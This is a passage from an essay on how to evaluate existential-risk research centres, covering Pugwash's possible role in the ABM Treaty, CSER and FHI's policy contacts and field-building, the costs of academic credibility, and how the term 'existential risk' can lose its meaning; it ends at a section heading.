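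The ABM Treaty shows how the contacts might have worked. American scientists had concluded that defences against nuclear missiles would make both countries less safe. Each side's cheapest response to the other's defences would be to build more warheads, and in a crisis each would be tempted to strike first, because its own defences would then have to stop only a weakened retaliation. The Americans put this argument to Soviet scientists at Pugwash and smaller meetings that grew out of it. The Soviet scientists are supposed to have passed it to their leaders, who agreed to limit missile defences.

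There is less evidence for each successive step. The head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical of the argument in January 1964 and more sympathetic later that year, after informal meetings with American scientists. Two Americans who had met him before and after thought those meetings had caused the change. Soviet participants certainly had connections to Leonid Brezhnev and other leaders, and Soviet officials sat in on a meeting of a joint study group in December 1967. But there is very little evidence that any scientist made the case to a leader directly.

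Evangelista cites a draft memorandum from the archive of the Russian Academy of Sciences, written in September 1972 for the Academy's governing body. In it, Mikhail Millionshchikov, a leading Soviet participant in Pugwash, reviewed the movement's fifteen years. He wrote that governments had taken up several of its proposals and used them in drafting treaties, and he named six agreements, including the test ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the ABM Treaty. The memorandum is good evidence of how an insider saw the conferences, or wanted the Academy to see them, but weak evidence that they contributed to the agreements. Millionshchikov was judging his own movement, and credit for six agreements is far more than the surviving evidence can support.

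There may be little more evidence to find. *Matthew Evangelista, 1994* (Russian Peace and Democracy, 1994), a set of interviewer's notes, records that the Soviet archives held less than one might hope. Kraft and colleagues point out that many relevant sources are still classified. They think Pugwash arguably changed the climate of opinion in which governments made policy, and "may have" influenced policy directly. They also call Evangelista's book the only in-depth study to place the Soviet Pugwash group within international politics, so the best case for networks depends heavily on one scholar's reading of incomplete records. Kubbig (1998), using sources that nobody had systematically evaluated, found that Pugwash was historically significant as a forum but had clear limitations.

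*The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) offers one of several remaining rival explanations, focusing on the American side. A group of American experts developed the theory of arms control, the American government chose it as the basis for negotiations, and the ideas then spread to the Soviet Union and into the ABM Treaty. This account supports the view that expert networks matter, but it stresses a network within the United States and an official route to the Soviet Union. If American negotiators would have made the same argument anyway, Pugwash may only have delivered it a few years earlier.

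Soviet leaders may also have decided that missile defence didn't work, in which case they gave up almost nothing by accepting a limit on it. They wanted an arms-control agreement for its own sake. Money mattered too. Evangelista himself lists the cost of the arms race among the other influences, along with memories of the Second World War and the rough equality of the two arsenals. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000), writing on the end of the Cold War, complained that scholars had produced dozens of complex models of the influence of ideas but only a few bare accounts of the economic pressures on the Soviet Union. People who compare a detailed explanation with a sketchy one tend to favour the detailed one, whichever is true.

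The contacts probably changed some Soviet scientists' minds, and they plausibly made the treaty somewhat more likely because leaders were already inclined to sign. That would be a large achievement for a series of conferences, even though the treaty did not stop the Soviet arsenal from growing.

Pugwash also had an advantage that most network projects lack. It met the third condition for a useful contact unusually well, because Soviet scientists had hardly any other chance to hear the American argument from people they trusted. *The paradox of state strength* (Evangelista, 1995) found that after Soviet institutions changed in 1989, people promoting disarmament across borders were freer to make their case but less effective at getting their policies adopted. One likely reason is that privileged access to a few leaders is less useful once many other groups can reach them. In his 2023 lecture,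 Evangelista observed that contacts between China and America are already so extensive that meetings of arms-control scientists are no longer so "special". A British research centre that wants to brief ministers has the same problem, because many other people already do so.

Luck also played a part. In the early 1980s the American scientists Frank von Hippel and Jeremy Stone began exchanging visits with a committee of Soviet scientists led by the physicist Evgenii Velikhov. Von Hippel writes in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* that Velikhov accompanied Gorbachev, then a young member of the party leadership, to Britain in December 1984 and later became a close adviser to him. In Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race*, a Soviet member of the committee recalls that several Americans dealt with Velikhov through the committee. The visits became much more valuable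 because of a promotion that nobody on the American side had arranged.

One message from these visits is unusually easy to date. In April 1985, Stone's hosts in Moscow were insisting that America give up its planned missile shield before any disarmament. Stone told them to reverse the order, because Americans would lose interest in paying for the shield if both sides began to cut their offensive weapons. Gorbachev dropped the condition for intermediate-range missiles in 1987. We can't credit Stone with the change, since it came two years later and Gorbachev had many other influences. But a historian can look for Stone's argument in later Soviet documents because we know who said what, where and when, and few research centres keep such good records of their own meetings.

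The people a research centre hopes to influence may also influence the centre. The Soviet government hoped to use Pugwash for propaganda, and Kraft and colleagues note that critics have described Western scientists who campaigned for arms control as unwitting assets of Soviet foreign policy. Those critics may be unfair, but a funder should ask how a contact might change the centre. CSER wrote in 2019 that its links with industry help to "nudge powerful companies towards more responsible practices", but a company may build such links in the hope of influencing its critics.

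Finally, we can't tell from Pugwash how often such projects succeed. Scholars study it because it looks like a success, and nobody has a full list of the Cold War meetings that achieved nothing. A low success rate might be acceptable if the rare successes are large enough, but to argue this, one needs an estimate of the rate as well as a famous example.

### Contacts made by existential-risk organisations

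In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a recently founded American non-profit, held a conference in Puerto Rico that brought together AI researchers and people who worried about the technology's long-term risks. CSER helped to organise it. CSER's *About us* says the conference was part of establishing the field of long-term AI safety and led to an open letter in which thousands of research leaders backed work on safe and beneficial AI. Elon Musk, who attended, then gave the institute $10 million. In July 2015 the institute used his gift and money from Open Philanthropy to award about $7 million to 37 research projects.

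The conference produced a letter, a research agenda and, less directly, a round of grants. The grants are the best evidence of change, since signing a letter doesn't commit anyone to anything. But Musk had been warning publicly about AI since 2014 and might have paid for safety research anyway, and some of the researchers might have done similar work with other money. An evaluator could compare how much safety research the grant winners published over the next five years with how much was published by applicants who narrowly missed a grant. There is a group to compare against because the institute turned down far more applicants than it funded.

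The timing makes it unclear how much credit CSER deserves. CSER says its first postdoctoral researchers started in September 2015, eight months after the conference. It also says workshops it helped organise at the Vatican contributed to the papal encyclical on climate change, which appeared in June 2015. In both cases the centre must have relied mostly on contacts that its founders and advisers already had. These episodes suggest that good contacts are useful, but they don't show that research projects build them.

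Cambridge students, mentored by CSER researchers, set up an All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, an informal group of British members of Parliament. CSER's 2019 update reports that the group had hired two coordinators and held an event in Parliament called *Global Pandemics: Is the UK Prepared?*, with speakers from CSER, FHI and the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine. The update dates the event to November 2019, but CSER published the update several months before then, so the correct year is presumably 2018.

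The staff and the event are products. They show that the students had created something that could outlast their degrees, which is more than many student projects achieve. Covid-19 reached Britain early in 2020, very soon after the event, and provided a good test of the event's effect. If the event mattered, the members who attended should have asked about testing, protective equipment or border controls earlier or more often than similar members who stayed away. Parliament publishes its members' questions and speeches, so the comparison needs little more than an attendance list, though it would have to allow for the fact that members who chose to attend probably already cared about pandemics.

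CSER made a bolder claim about the EU's ethics guidelines for AI. Two of its researchers responded to a draft, and CSER wrote that their advice "helped influence" the guidelines, "affecting behaviour across Europe". The first part is easy to check by listing the changes the researchers asked for, seeing which appear in the final text, and finding out whether other respondents asked for the same ones. The second part is much harder to check because it needs evidence that companies behaved differently because of voluntary guidelines.

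The work with the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction looks more promising, because the office asked for it. Sundaram and Mani wrote their review to inform a briefing note on hazards with catastrophic or existential potential. The office and the International Science Council produced the note in 2023 with CSER and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance. The review's acknowledgements name people at the office and the council, so an evaluator would know whom to interview.

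However, the published review is dated May 2025, two years after the note, and refers to work from 2024 and 2025, so it is unclear how much of it the note's writers had seen. The office's later actions are a more important test. The note was supposed to build on the office's existing definitions of hazards. If later editions of those definitions cover extreme scenarios that earlier editions left out, and staff say the note prompted the change, the tie has affected a decision. Risk would fall only if governments then prepared differently. They would also have to preserve the meaning of the terms when adopting them, which can't be taken for granted.

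CSER and the Simon Institute also set up a science-policy network on global catastrophic risk. Sundaram and Mani say it was meant to bring together experts from policy and academia, but they give no example of a decision it changed. That omission would be a serious fault in a request for more money, but not in an introduction to the field like theirs.

### Surveys and models of field-building

Dafoe called the broader purpose of research "field-building", meaning that it recruits, trains and connects people. Funders have tried to measure field-building more systematically than the effects of meetings with officials, because it is easier to count people who take a job than to find out whether ministers have changed their minds.

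In 2020 Open Philanthropy surveyed people whom it expected to do valuable work on the long-term future and asked what had drawn them into it. Such a survey can show which books, groups and programmes these people remember as important, but not how often any of them works, because it leaves out everyone who had the same experience and did something else. If 60 of the people surveyed credited a summer school, they would be 60% of its attendees if 100 people had attended but only 1% if 6,000 had, and some of the 60 might have entered the field anyway.

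Someone may also say that a book, a friend and a fellowship were each essential to their career, and counting each as a full success would count that career three times. People who hope for future grants may be reluctant to tell a foundation that the programmes it funds made no difference to them.

The Center for AI Safety, an American research non-profit, published a cost-effectiveness model of field-building programmes in 2023. It measured their benefit in years of research, adjusted for quality, and compared what participants would do with the programme and without it. In a simplified form:

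extra research years = N × (p₁ − p₀) × T × q

Here N is the number of participants, p₁ is the share who enter the field, p₀ is the share who would have entered it without the programme, T is the number of years they stay, and q is the quality of their work compared with a standard researcher's. Comparing p₁ with p₀ is right, but nobody can observe p₀. The table uses invented figures to show how much the result depends on p₀. In it, a programme costs $400,000 and has 20 participants, of whom 70% enter the field for five years and do work worth half that of a standard researcher.

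| Share who would have entered anyway | Extra research years | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20 | $20,000 |
| 50% | 10 | $40,000 |
| 65% | 2.5 | $160,000 |

The programme looks excellent in the first row and rather expensive in the last, although the same 14 people hold the same jobs in both.

Organisers often estimate p₀ by asking former participants what they would have done otherwise, but most people can't answer that reliably. They tend to be grateful to a programme they enjoyed, and stories about how a career began usually include a turning point, so they may give the programme too much credit. Selection adds to the problem, because a careful programme admits applicants who already know a lot about the subject and badly want to work on it, and these people are the most likely to succeed without help. A better admissions process will therefore make the alumni look more impressive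 even if the programme teaches them nothing.

Missing replies also make survey results uncertain. If 60% of alumni answer a survey and 90% of those work in the field, the share among all alumni could be anywhere from 54% to 94%. People who have left the field have less reason to reply, so the true share is probably below 90%. Organisers can often narrow the range by looking up the current jobs of those who didn't reply.

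The best test uses a comparison group, and the applicants a programme narrowly rejected can usually serve as one. Suppose that 14 of 20 participants enter the field, and so do 10 of the 20 next-best applicants. The programme's effect is then closer to four additional people than to 14. Four may be an overestimate, because the admitted group was slightly stronger to begin with. It may also be an underestimate if the rejected applicants joined a similar programme.

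A lottery among borderline applicants would remove the first of these problems. Shahar Avin of CSER has studied three research funders, two in New Zealand and one in Germany, that choose some grants partly at random. The funders do this to encourage novel ideas, but the same method would give a training programme a fair comparison between people it admitted and people it didn't.

One small group won't settle the question. With 20 people on each side, a difference between 70% and 50% is compatible with anything from a loss of about 10 percentage points to a gain of about 50. If five successive years showed the same pattern, the range would narrow to a gain of roughly 7 to 33 points. Programmes should therefore ask the same questions every year and pool the answers.

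Even an ideal study of this kind would measure only the first stage of Dafoe's model. A new researcher is an asset, but the risk falls only if somebody later makes a better decision because of that person's work. Some effects could even be negative, since a graduate of an AI safety course may join a company and speed up development of the systems that the course warned about. Alumni surveys should count these people separately instead of treating everyone who "works in AI" as a success.

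### What to record before the project starts

Expectations of a network, like the claims in a causal chain, should be on paper before any results arrive. Before the first meeting, a proposer should record:

1. The people or offices the project should reach, and the contact the centre already has with each. Without this, old friendships will look like new ties.
2. The decisions those people may influence, with rough dates. "The next revision of the hazard definitions" is specific enough to check, while "future policy" isn't.
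3. What the centre could tell them that they would not otherwise hear, and who else advises them.
4. The probability that each person will ask for advice, or act on it, within a stated number of years.
5. A comparison, such as similar officials whom the centre did not invite, applicants it narrowly rejected, or the draft of a document before the centre commented on it.
6. Who will check the results, and when. This should be someone who doesn't depend on the project's success.

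During the project, the centre should briefly log each substantial exchange, with the date, the people present, the main point and any reply. Some officials won't want their names in a published report, so the centre can keep the log private and show it to the outside assessor, who can interview the officials in confidence.

With these probabilities, a centre can learn something even from a small project. Suppose it gives each of ten officials a 30% chance of asking for its advice within three years, so it expects about three to ask. If the officials decide independently and the estimates are right, the chance that none will ask is less than 3%. If none does, the centre has good reason to think it overrated its contacts and to lower its estimates in the next proposal.

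## Testing the claim that a project builds credibility

Credibility is an audience's readiness to take an organisation's judgement seriously. An official who knows a centre well may still ignore its advice if the centre lacks credibility. Credibility with one audience may not help with another. For example, a book that impresses newspaper readers may embarrass its writer's colleagues. The claim that a project will build credibility therefore means little until the proposer names the audience.

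### Three audiences

Most centres need the respect of the disciplines their researchers come from, of officials, and of the public.

A centre gains standing in a discipline by publishing good work where specialists will read it. When AI researchers doubted that there was any real science in AI safety, FHI's staff began publishing at AI conferences, which Sandberg thinks helped make the subject respectable. A centre uses up some of this standing when it asks specialists to work on a question that seems odd to them. It also loses standing by doing careless work or ignoring what specialists already know.

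Officials want advice that is accurate, usable and on time. During the Covid-19 pandemic, FHI researchers set up a forecasting project that gave several governments tailored analysis. A centre uses up credibility with officials when it asks for something hard to deliver, such as a new law, and can lose it by raising a false alarm or seeming to promote a cause.

Public standing comes from books, broadcasts and well-known supporters, and a centre draws on it when it asks people to back a policy. Supporters can also damage it. Ough recounts in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that Elon Musk praised Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and later gave FHI money, but that his enthusiasm came to endanger the institute's reputation.

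People who warn of rare catastrophes find it especially hard to earn trust. Suppose a centre correctly says that each of ten independent disasters has a 5% chance of happening this decade. There is a 60% chance that none will happen (0.95¹⁰), and the centre will then appear to have raised ten false alarms. If the warning is about human extinction, nobody would survive to credit the centre with being right. A centre therefore has to earn trust on other subjects, which is probably the best argument for indirect work to gain credibility. The argument depends on that trust carrying over to existential risk.

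Even complete credibility on the right subject may not be enough to get a warning acted on. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) describes the space shuttle *Challenger* disaster. The day before the launch in January 1986, Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at the company that supplied the shuttle's rocket seals warned that the weather was too cold to launch safely. They had designed the system. Their managers agreed at first, then overruled them after NASA officials objected to another delay. The shuttle exploded and killed its crew of seven. Few research centres will know as much about a risk as those engineers did, and their warning still failed because acting on it was inconvenient.

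The value of credibility can be written simply:

expected gain = n × (p₁ − p₀) × v

The gain from a project's added credibility depends on how many requests the centre will make about existential risk, how much the credibility raises the chance that the audience accepts each one, and the value of an accepted request. If the project raises that chance from 10% to 12% and the centre makes two requests, the centre can expect 0.04 more acceptances. If the centre never makes a request, the gain is zero.

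### The Dasgupta review

The most disputed case in the 2019 exchange was the biodiversity review that Dasgupta, chair of CSER's board, was to lead for the British government. According to CSER, the review aimed to "explore ways to enhance the natural environment and deliver prosperity".

Ó hÉigeartaigh did not expect Dasgupta to present biodiversity loss as an existential risk, and leaned towards thinking it isn't one. At most, he thought, the review might raise some worst-case scenarios and refer them to centres like CSER. Existential risk had been "a flaky-seeming topic not so long ago", and he argued that officials would find the field more trustworthy if they saw a scholar with links to it doing useful work on a problem they already accepted. That would help bring existential risks within the "Overton window", the range of ideas that people in politics treat as respectable.

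John replied that political attention for existential risk is limited, so Dasgupta's influence was a drawback. The more seriously ministers took him, the more he might distract them from larger dangers. Another commenter added that caveats would not help, because an influential person who recommends attention to a lesser risk is still recommending it, however many qualifications they add.

Both arguments depend on what would have happened if Dasgupta had refused to lead the review. The government had already decided to hold it, so somebody else would presumably have led it, and ministers would then have spent much of the same time on biodiversity. The only distraction that John could fairly blame on Dasgupta is the extra attention that his reputation attracted.

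The same reasoning reduces the likely benefit. As Ó hÉigeartaigh said, the government chose Dasgupta for his own work on the subject, so the appointment shows that officials trusted him, not that they trusted CSER. For CSER to gain, officials had to notice his connection with it and think better of its other researchers as a result. They then had to listen to those researchers on a subject such as engineered disease, for which different officials may be responsible. Nobody in the thread offered evidence for any of these steps.

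Ó hÉigeartaigh described a more promising route in his remarks on biosecurity. He thought a centre that proved competent on the biological risks governments already manage could persuade them to consider more extreme ones. The centre would use the same expertise for both, often with the same officials.

The modest case for the review is easier to accept because CSER committed few resources. Ó hÉigeartaigh said that biodiversity took up a small part of the centre's resources, and that the professor doing its leading work on the subject was not paid from its grants. As with the rankings report, a small chance of benefit could justify so little effort, but not hiring a biodiversity team.

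The Treasury published the review in February 2021, and the government issued a formal response that June. British officials became more interested in extreme risks at about the same time, but Sandberg gives reasons for this other than the review. He writes that the pandemic had made global risks far more salient to decision-makers and that FHI's past work had shown it to be a useful partner. In 2021 FHI's researchers and CSER's Haydn Belfield helped to write *Future Proof*, a report on Britain's resilience to extreme risks, which the Paymaster General mentioned favourably in a speech. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, quoted Ord's *The Precipice* to the UN General Assembly in the same year.

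*Future Proof* and *The Precipice* were both openly about extreme risks, so these successes did not depend on a review of biodiversity. Sandberg was writing the history of his own institute and had no particular reason to look for Dasgupta's influence, so the review may have helped existential-risk research in ways he didn't see, but there is no evidence that it did.

An evaluator could still look for a referral of the kind Ó hÉigeartaigh described, which would have left a letter, a contract or a grant. The evaluator could also compare departments that worked on the review with departments that did not, since the pandemic affected both. Suppose that requests for CSER's advice rose from two a year to ten in the first group, and from three to eleven in the second. Both groups would have made eight more requests a year, so the comparison would give no reason to credit the review.

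### Whether attention is a fixed quantity

John's objection seems to depend on attention being fixed, which Ó hÉigeartaigh denied. Both may have been arguing about the wrong quantity. A minister's working hours are certainly limited, but the relevant question is which other subjects lose time when biodiversity gains it.

An official might work 2,000 hours a year, spend ten of them on existential risks, and need to find 20 hours for the biodiversity review. If she takes the 20 hours evenly from all her work, she loses six minutes of work on existential risks. If she takes them evenly from the 50 hours she sets aside for long-term dangers, which include the ten on existential risks, she loses four hours, or 40 times as much.

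The objection is therefore most serious when officials put the two subjects in the same category. This is a problem for the credibility argument, which also works best when officials see a connection between them. If a centre presents biodiversity as related to existential risk, officials are more likely to extend their trust in its biodiversity work to its work on existential risk, but they are also more likely to spend time on biodiversity that was set aside for existential risk.

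Attention can grow over several years. A review may help to interest a government in long-term dangers, and an interested government can hire more people to work on them. Attention is less likely to grow during a crisis or in the last weeks before a decision, when the same few people have to deal with everything, so a centre should be more careful about raising lesser risks at those times.

### The experiments on AI headlines

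The best experimental evidence on distraction comes from a different dispute. Critics of existential-risk research often claim that talk of AI destroying humanity draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

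Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to one of four groups. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, another read five about its immediate risks, a third read five about its benefits, and the fourth read none. In the first experiment, participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes. In the second, they rated how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how great their impact would be. In the third, they answered all three questions.

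The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment, and by 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. In the first experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated AI 0.18 points more capable of causing immediate harms. In the third, every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

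In the second experiment, however, the existential headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, so some results were likely to appear significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the fall narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (an adjusted P of 0.051, against 0.05). The larger third experiment found a non-significant rise of 0.11 points. Its figures imply a 95% range from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a large distraction effect is unlikely, but a small one is possible.

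This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make the public stop worrying about present harms. It is much weaker evidence about officials, because a participant can rate every danger highly, but a minister doesn't have time to deal with every danger. The participants also answered right after reading a few headlines, whereas a government review may occupy a department for two years.

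Another difference is that John feared concern about a lesser risk would crowd out concern about existential ones, while the distraction hypothesis is that concern about existential risks crowds out concern about lesser ones. One of the groups read only about immediate harms, so the data could be used to study John's fear in the case of AI. Even then, two kinds of harm from AI are more closely related than species loss and engineered disease, because regulating AI companies might reduce both kinds of harm, while protecting wetlands will not make a laboratory safer.

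The post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* draws a broader conclusion from the same study, recommending that claims of distraction be assumed false in general, while allowing for exceptions. Hoes's more careful wording in a University of Zurich news release fits the evidence better. She said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. For a project like the Dasgupta review, the study is a reason to doubt that distraction is inevitable, but someone would need to look at officials' diaries, budgets or staffing to find out whether it happened.

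### What academic standing costs

FHI made sacrifices for academic respectability in its early years. Its first major project, which the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008, was about the ethics of human enhancement. Between November 2005 and July 2007 the institute produced 40 journal papers and 43 other articles and chapters, a very large output for a handful of researchers. Sandberg concedes that a fair amount of this work may have been done more to satisfy grants than to further the institute's purpose. Academic expectations also limited whom FHI could hire, because faculty members from outside the institute sat on its appointment panels.

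By about 2010 FHI had concluded that enhancement was likely to matter much less in the coming years than catastrophic risks and AI. Its early work on enhancement had still helped to pay for what Sandberg calls a "protected space" in which researchers could also pursue the questions they cared about. FHI had begun with only three years of funding and might not have lasted without the enhancement work. A centre with other funding would have had little reason to do the same.

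Academic incentives can also change what a centre values. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of FHI, told Ough that the philosophy faculty's "currency" was well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI's was ideas that could improve the world. A researcher who needs a permanent post in the faculty has to produce those papers, and after several years may have an excellent reputation but no work that helps anyone reduce a risk.

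### What happened to FHI without it

FHI's later history shows the harm in neglecting credibility with the host university. Parliament and the United Nations invited FHI's researchers to speak, and donors gave it more money than it could use, but its own faculty thought less of it. Sandberg reports that FHI once had to read and write 308 emails to access a small grant that the university had already approved. Much of Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant went unspent because of limits on hiring. FHI's largest team, which worked on AI governance, left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts.

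Sandberg blames the faculty, but he also says that FHI did not invest enough in university politics to build a stable relationship with the faculty, and that it misjudged several times how other parts of the university would receive its messages. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had worked at FHI, is more critical. In a comment that Ough quotes, he wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative".

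Many of the quarrels that Ough describes were about administration rather than intellectual independence. FHI staff used the wrong email service and travelled without risk assessments. The institute bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, leaving the faculty with the bill. Following the rules would have taken some time, but FHI could have done so without studying different questions or softening its conclusions. An unusual research centre can gain a good deal of institutional goodwill by following such rules, and should do so before it considers changing its research to please others.

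FHI also could not use its standing with one audience to influence another. It asked Open Philanthropy to press the university's vice-chancellor for more autonomy, and staff told Ough that Oxford reacted badly. FHI's poor relationship with Oxford then limited what it could do for governments. Jan Kulveit, who led the Covid forecasting project, wanted to extend it to cover the whole world and warn of a second wave. Donors offered the money, but accepting it through the university proved too difficult, so the extension never happened.

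The causes of the closure are still uncertain. Oxford told Bostrom that it lacked the capacity to manage the institute, and gave Ough only a general statement. In 2023 the university suspended Bostrom while it investigated a racist email he sent in 1996, for which he had apologised. It concluded that he was not a racist. According to Bostrom, it later said the email played no part in the closure. Internal management was also a problem. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran FHI's programme for young researchers, wrote in his 2021 resignation letter that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research before relations with the university.

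The Global Priorities Institute, in the same faculty as FHI, complicates the lesson. Ough describes it as "less zany" and easier for other academics to understand, and notes that it had outlasted FHI. Its economics programme placed former students at Stanford, MIT and other leading universities. But it too closed, at the end of July 2025. A proposer therefore can't assume that academic respectability will keep a centre open, although institutes close for many reasons and this closure doesn't show that respectability is useless.

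### AI safety outside the universities

Many AI safety researchers now work for companies or non-profits and have little need for academic approval. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, this gives them more money and computing power and lets them publish results without waiting for academic reviewers. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compares to three years in other fields. To someone who expects dangerous AI very soon, avoiding that delay may matter more than academic approval.

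The main drawback is weaker scrutiny. Researchers in natural language processing have complained that newcomers who study the inner workings of language models often "reinvent" existing methods because they pay little attention to the established conferences. Other researchers have compared studies of scheming by AI systems with research from 50 years ago on language in apes. They fear that a small community of people who already expect AI to behave badly will read too much into its behaviour.

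These problems make the research worse, so they would matter even if nobody outside the field noticed them. A centre can reduce them without joining a university, for example by paying a sceptical specialist to review a paper before publication. The review would take days or weeks and would test the work more directly than a prestigious affiliation does.

Transformer also argues that the field gave up the "inherited legitimacy" of academia, and points out that most American adults trust scientists to act in the public interest. That loss is harder to measure. Until quite recently, most academics regarded AI alignment, the attempt to make AI act according to human values, as a fringe subject. It became popular in computer science departments as the idea of powerful AI became more mainstream. Better AI systems may have done more for the field's reputation than any project designed to improve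 it, much as the pandemic did for research on global risks. The researchers who benefited still needed good work to show when people became interested.

### Why the field needs some purists

Ó hÉigeartaigh's approach needs to be balanced by the "purists" he mentioned in 2019, who press only the largest risks. If every centre talks to officials only about risks those officials already accept, they may never hear that some risks could be hundreds of times larger than others. Diplomatic researchers may also get used to avoiding the subject. Someone who has spent ten years earning a ministry's trust could lose it by making an unwelcome demand, and can always find a reason to delay.

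Four years after Ó hÉigeartaigh said it was too early to make such a demand about AI, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Price writes that by autumn 2023 people were discussing the question in the White House and 10 Downing Street. The signatories' authority came mostly from their work on AI. This is only one case, but it suggests that a centre preparing to make a demand about AI should earn its credibility by working on AI rather than on a related but more comfortable subject.

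Being blunt exposes purists to dismissal. In 2023 *Nature*'s editors told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and dismissed narratives about existential risk as fearmongering. Price, one of CSER's founders, answered that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He thought the journal had nothing like the expertise needed to rule the danger out. His principle supports giving purists a hearing, but it does not establish that one risk should get all the attention. Price himself wants the same community to work on AI's near and distant dangers together.

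Blunt warnings may also fail to move the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about extinction have not produced sustained public action on AI. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't connect extinction with their own lives. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they recommend talking about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. Several of them work for advocacy or campaigning organisations, so they know the problem well but also have a stake in the findings.

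Their finding is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's, because a headline can make people believe a danger is more serious without making them do anything about it. The greater worry for purists is that a public campaign about jobs may win only a law about jobs. Campaigners who want to prevent extinction should check that the measure they are asking for would also help with that.

The purists may also be wrong about which risk is largest. If everyone in the field pressed for the same measure, nobody would be left with the standing to correct that mistake. It is safer for a few organisations to press for the measure under their own names, while others maintain broader relations with officials and tell them honestly how they rank the risks.

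### Signs that credibility has a purpose

A centre that is building credibility in order to use it can usually answer a few practical questions:

- **What will it ask for?** It can name a request, the people who could grant it, and a rough date. FHI's papers at AI conferences had an obvious use, because the people it was trying to impress were the same people it wanted to work on safety.
- **Has it ever spent any?** It has told a friendly official something unwelcome, or advised against a popular plan. If its advice has never annoyed anyone, it may have been choosing advice that wouldn't.
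- **Has it given up a popular subject?** FHI did this with human enhancement, although academics and the public were still very interested in it.

A centre may also have started to treat credibility as the aim. One sign is that it counts citations, invitations and newsletter subscribers but can't say what it did with the attention. For example, CSER's 2019 update records that Ó hÉigeartaigh was one of "50 experts exclusively invited" to a forum in Dubai, without mentioning anything he asked for there. One such line is normal in a short report to a board, but a whole report of them would be a bad sign. Another sign is that the centre leaves existential risk out of its meetings with officials year after year, so they come to trust it only on other subjects. The clearest sign is that the centre keeps postponing a request because its standing is not yet high enough. A funder can guard against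 this by agreeing a date for the request at the start, and by giving the next proposal no credit for reputation if the centre has not asked by then.

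## Keeping the term existential risk from losing its meaning

A centre that asks officials to act on an existential risk needs them to know what the term means. The critic in the 2019 exchange feared that indirect projects would dilute the term, but nobody in the exchange explained how that would happen or offered evidence that it had.

### How a term loses its meaning

The process the critic feared would go roughly like this:

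1. A small group uses a term for something narrow and attaches a strong claim to it. Here, the claim is that a few dangers could end humanity's future and deserve far more attention than they get.
2. The claim persuades some people, and the term starts to bring its users attention or money.
3. Someone who works on a neighbouring problem adopts the term, perhaps sincerely believing that it applies.
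4. Others copy them. Each new user gets the whole benefit of the term, while everyone who uses it shares the loss of precision.
5. Listeners notice that the term usually refers to something less serious, and they stop reacting to it. The original group has to find other words for its claim.

Suppose an official receives ten briefings a year labelled "existential risk", and all ten concern humanity's survival or permanent future. Some years later she receives fifty with that label, and only ten of them do. The people who write those ten have changed nothing, but the label no longer gives her a reason to open their briefings first. The damage is greatest when people are too busy to read beyond the label, as officials often are.

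### Conceptual stretching and concept creep

The political scientist Sartori (1970), in *Concept Misformation in Comparative Politics*, complained that his colleagues had begun to compare countries all over the world using Western concepts, and had made the concepts fit by letting them become vague. He distinguished the things a concept covers from the properties it requires of them. He argued that the proper way to cover more things is to drop a required property openly, which he called climbing a ladder of abstraction. "Civil service" fits only countries with a modern state, "administration" fits more societies, and "staff" fits almost any political arrangement. Each term requires less than the one before, but its requirements are still clear.

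Conceptual stretching is different. People apply the same word to new cases and leave it unclear which of the old properties still hold.

The terms for large disasters range from narrow to broad. "Existential risk" covers more than "human extinction" because it does not require everyone to die, and "global catastrophic risk" covers still more because it does not require the harm to be permanent. Calling a recoverable pandemic an existential risk, without saying whether the harm must be permanent, stretches the concept.

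Sartori also suggests testing a concept by asking what it excludes. Political scientists of the 1950s built a theory around the word "group" but never said what didn't count as a group. He thought the word could serve as a chapter heading but could not guide research. He also thought that saying everything is a matter of degree didn't solve the problem, because people must first know what they are measuring. Ord's method of measuring risk factors also requires knowing what counts as an existential catastrophe. If the fall of any national government counted, the probability of one this century would be close to 100%, and hardly any factor could raise it.

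In *Concept Creep* (2016), the psychologist Nick Haslam described a similar widening of his own discipline's ideas of harm. A concept creeps "vertically" when people apply it to milder cases, and "horizontally" when they apply it to new kinds of case. Researchers first studied bullying as repeated, deliberate aggression by stronger children against weaker ones. The concept then spread horizontally to offices and the internet, and vertically to behaviour less clearly repeated or deliberate. Haslam did not regard all of this as a mistake, because a wider concept can help people take a neglected harm seriously.

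The meaning of "existential risk" can creep horizontally, to cover threats to things like a company or a language. This is easy to notice because nobody confuses a company with humanity. Vertical creep, which extends the term to global disasters that humanity could recover from, is more likely to mislead. If someone calls a long worldwide depression an existential risk, listeners may not notice that the world could recover, because the depression would still affect the whole world.

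### Revision, everyday use and co-option

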